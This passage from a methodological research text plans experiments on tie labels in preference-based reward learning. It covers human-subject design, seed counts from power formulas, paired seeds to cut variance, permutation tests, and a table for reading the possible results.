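A simulated teacher with a fixed threshold still has perfect knowledge of the true reward. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, calling their own preference method "effectively a diluted form of supervised learning" when a program supplies the answers. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists three differences between a program's labels and people's: people prefer to give less direct feedback, can label less of the data, and make errors.

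In the human arm, people would judge the same 1,000 pairs that the program judges, and would be randomly assigned to one of two groups. The first group would have buttons for "left", "right", "equal" and "can't tell", and after choosing "equal" they would say whether both robots failed, both succeeded or neither description fits. The second group would have to choose a side. The second group's answers would replace the coin tosses, since people who can't see a difference may still favour one side consistently.

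Each person would also judge the two kinds of check suggested earlier, identical clips and pairs with an obvious winner. If 50 people each judged four identical pairs and 80% of their answers were "equal", the standard error of that percentage would be about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more if people differ in how they use the "equal" button. The identical pairs should stay out of the training data, because the reward model predicts a gap of zero for them whatever it has learned.

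Removing careless participants can bias the comparison if one group loses the people who judged harder pairs. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rejected a participant, they gave the replacement exactly the same pairs. Doing the same here would keep the groups matched.

### How many runs?

Policy training needs far more runs than researchers usually carry out. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, PEBBLE's 105-point gain on task 9 came with standard deviations of 260 without the tie loss and 252 with it, over five seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\Delta$ at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

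$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds per arm, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two arms. The numbers from task 9 give 94. If the published standard deviations come from dividing by five rather than four, as they appear to, the answer is 117. With five seeds per arm, the chance of detecting such a gain is less than one in ten.

The number of seeds needed rises with the square of the precision required. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, reports that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per arm, and detecting 2 points takes 99. If the true gain on task 9 were half the reported one, the experiment would need 467 seeds per arm.

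Small samples also produce false positives. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five and found an even more significant difference (p = 0.0016).

The estimate of the spread can be wrong too. In one of Colas and colleagues' examples, an unlucky pilot of five runs would lead an experimenter to choose 7 seeds per arm when the experiment needs 17. They advise a pilot of at least 20 runs, more seeds than the formula gives, and a stricter significance level for multiple comparisons. Testing five comparisons at the 1% level raises the requirement on task 9 from 117 seeds per arm to 174, so six arms would take more than 1,000 runs.

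### Pairing the runs

The experimenter can reduce that number by giving every arm the same seeds and comparing the arms within each seed. If a seed produces an easy start, every arm benefits, and the advantage cancels in the difference. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that the variance of the average difference becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n},$$

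where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two arms' scores across seeds. When the spreads are similar, pairing multiplies the required number of seeds by $1-\rho$. The table applies this to task 9, starting from 117.

| Correlation between paired runs | Seeds needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 117 |
| 0.25 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 59 |
| 0.75 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 12 |

The smallest numbers need a few extra seeds because the formula assumes the spread is known. A negative correlation would make pairing worse than independent runs.

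Sharma tested the idea in a simulated economy where a government learns tax policy. Over 22 seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, a basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. Treating the runs as independent gave a 95% interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which is inconclusive because it includes zero. Pairing the same runs narrowed the interval to −0.052 to −0.027, which excludes zero.

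Correlations between runs with the same seed may be much lower in preference-based training. Two agents with the same seed behave identically only until their reward models lead them to different actions, and after that their experiences may have little in common. A pilot study would have to measure the correlation.

All the arms should share their clips and questions as well as the seed, and the experimenter should repeat the comparison on many independently collected sets. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained software agents on three separately collected batches of data, with eight seeds for each batch. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variation, and most of the rest came from the batch or from differences that neither the seed nor the batch explained. In the full loop, every arm can start from the same saved agent after its initial exploration. *Empirical Design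 in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends separate seeds for the agent and the environment, so that different algorithms can face the same starting conditions.

A simple test for paired runs reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five pairs give 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which misses the 5% level even if ties win every time. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) used eight paired seeds to compare ways of training language agents and corrected for six comparisons. With eight pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0078, just below the 0.0083 threshold at the correction's strictest step.

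Averages can hide what happened in individual runs, especially when each run either solves the task or fails completely. In *Teach it to stop*, a second cluster of results became visible only with the tenth seed. The experimenter should publish every run's score and compare the share of runs that solve the task between arms. Without pairing, detecting a rise in this share from 50% to 70% would take about 90 runs per arm.

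The fixed-clip stage trains reward models, which takes far less computation than training agents. If the ranking score varies between sets of clips with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, 16 sets are enough to detect a 5-point gain without pairing. A laboratory could run all six arms on 100 sets, then train policies only for the comparisons that remain undecided.

### From results to conclusions

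Before the experiment, the researchers should choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as 5 percentage points. They should call two arms equal only if the confidence interval for their difference lies within that margin, because a non-significant difference doesn't show that the arms are equal. The table shows what the main patterns of results would mean.

| Result | Most likely conclusion |
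|---|---|
| Real ties beat both placebo ties and discarding | The teacher's judgement carries useful information |
| Real and placebo ties help equally | The gain is regularisation |
| Real ties equal discarding, and both beat forced choice | The "equal" button helps by preventing guesses |
| The tie loss beats the soft label on the same ties | The loss function matters, whether or not the ties are informative |
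| Ranking stays the same, but success rises when the agent explores | The reward gives better guidance or encourages exploration |
| Ranking improves, but success doesn't | The reward recognises success but gives the agent too little guidance |
| Simulated ties help, but human ties don't | The gain depends on a teacher with unusual accuracy or the right threshold |
| Marked ties help much more than plain ties | Plain ties leave out whether both clips succeeded |
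| Real ties do worse than discarding | The ties are often wrong, or they erase useful differences |

Several causes may contribute at once. Suppose policies succeed 60% of the time when the developer discards ties, 65% with placebo ties and 75% with real ones. About 5 points of the 15-point gain would then require no judgement from the teacher, and the other 10 would depend on which pairs the teacher called equal. The split is approximate because the false ties in the placebo may have cancelled some of the benefit of regularisation.
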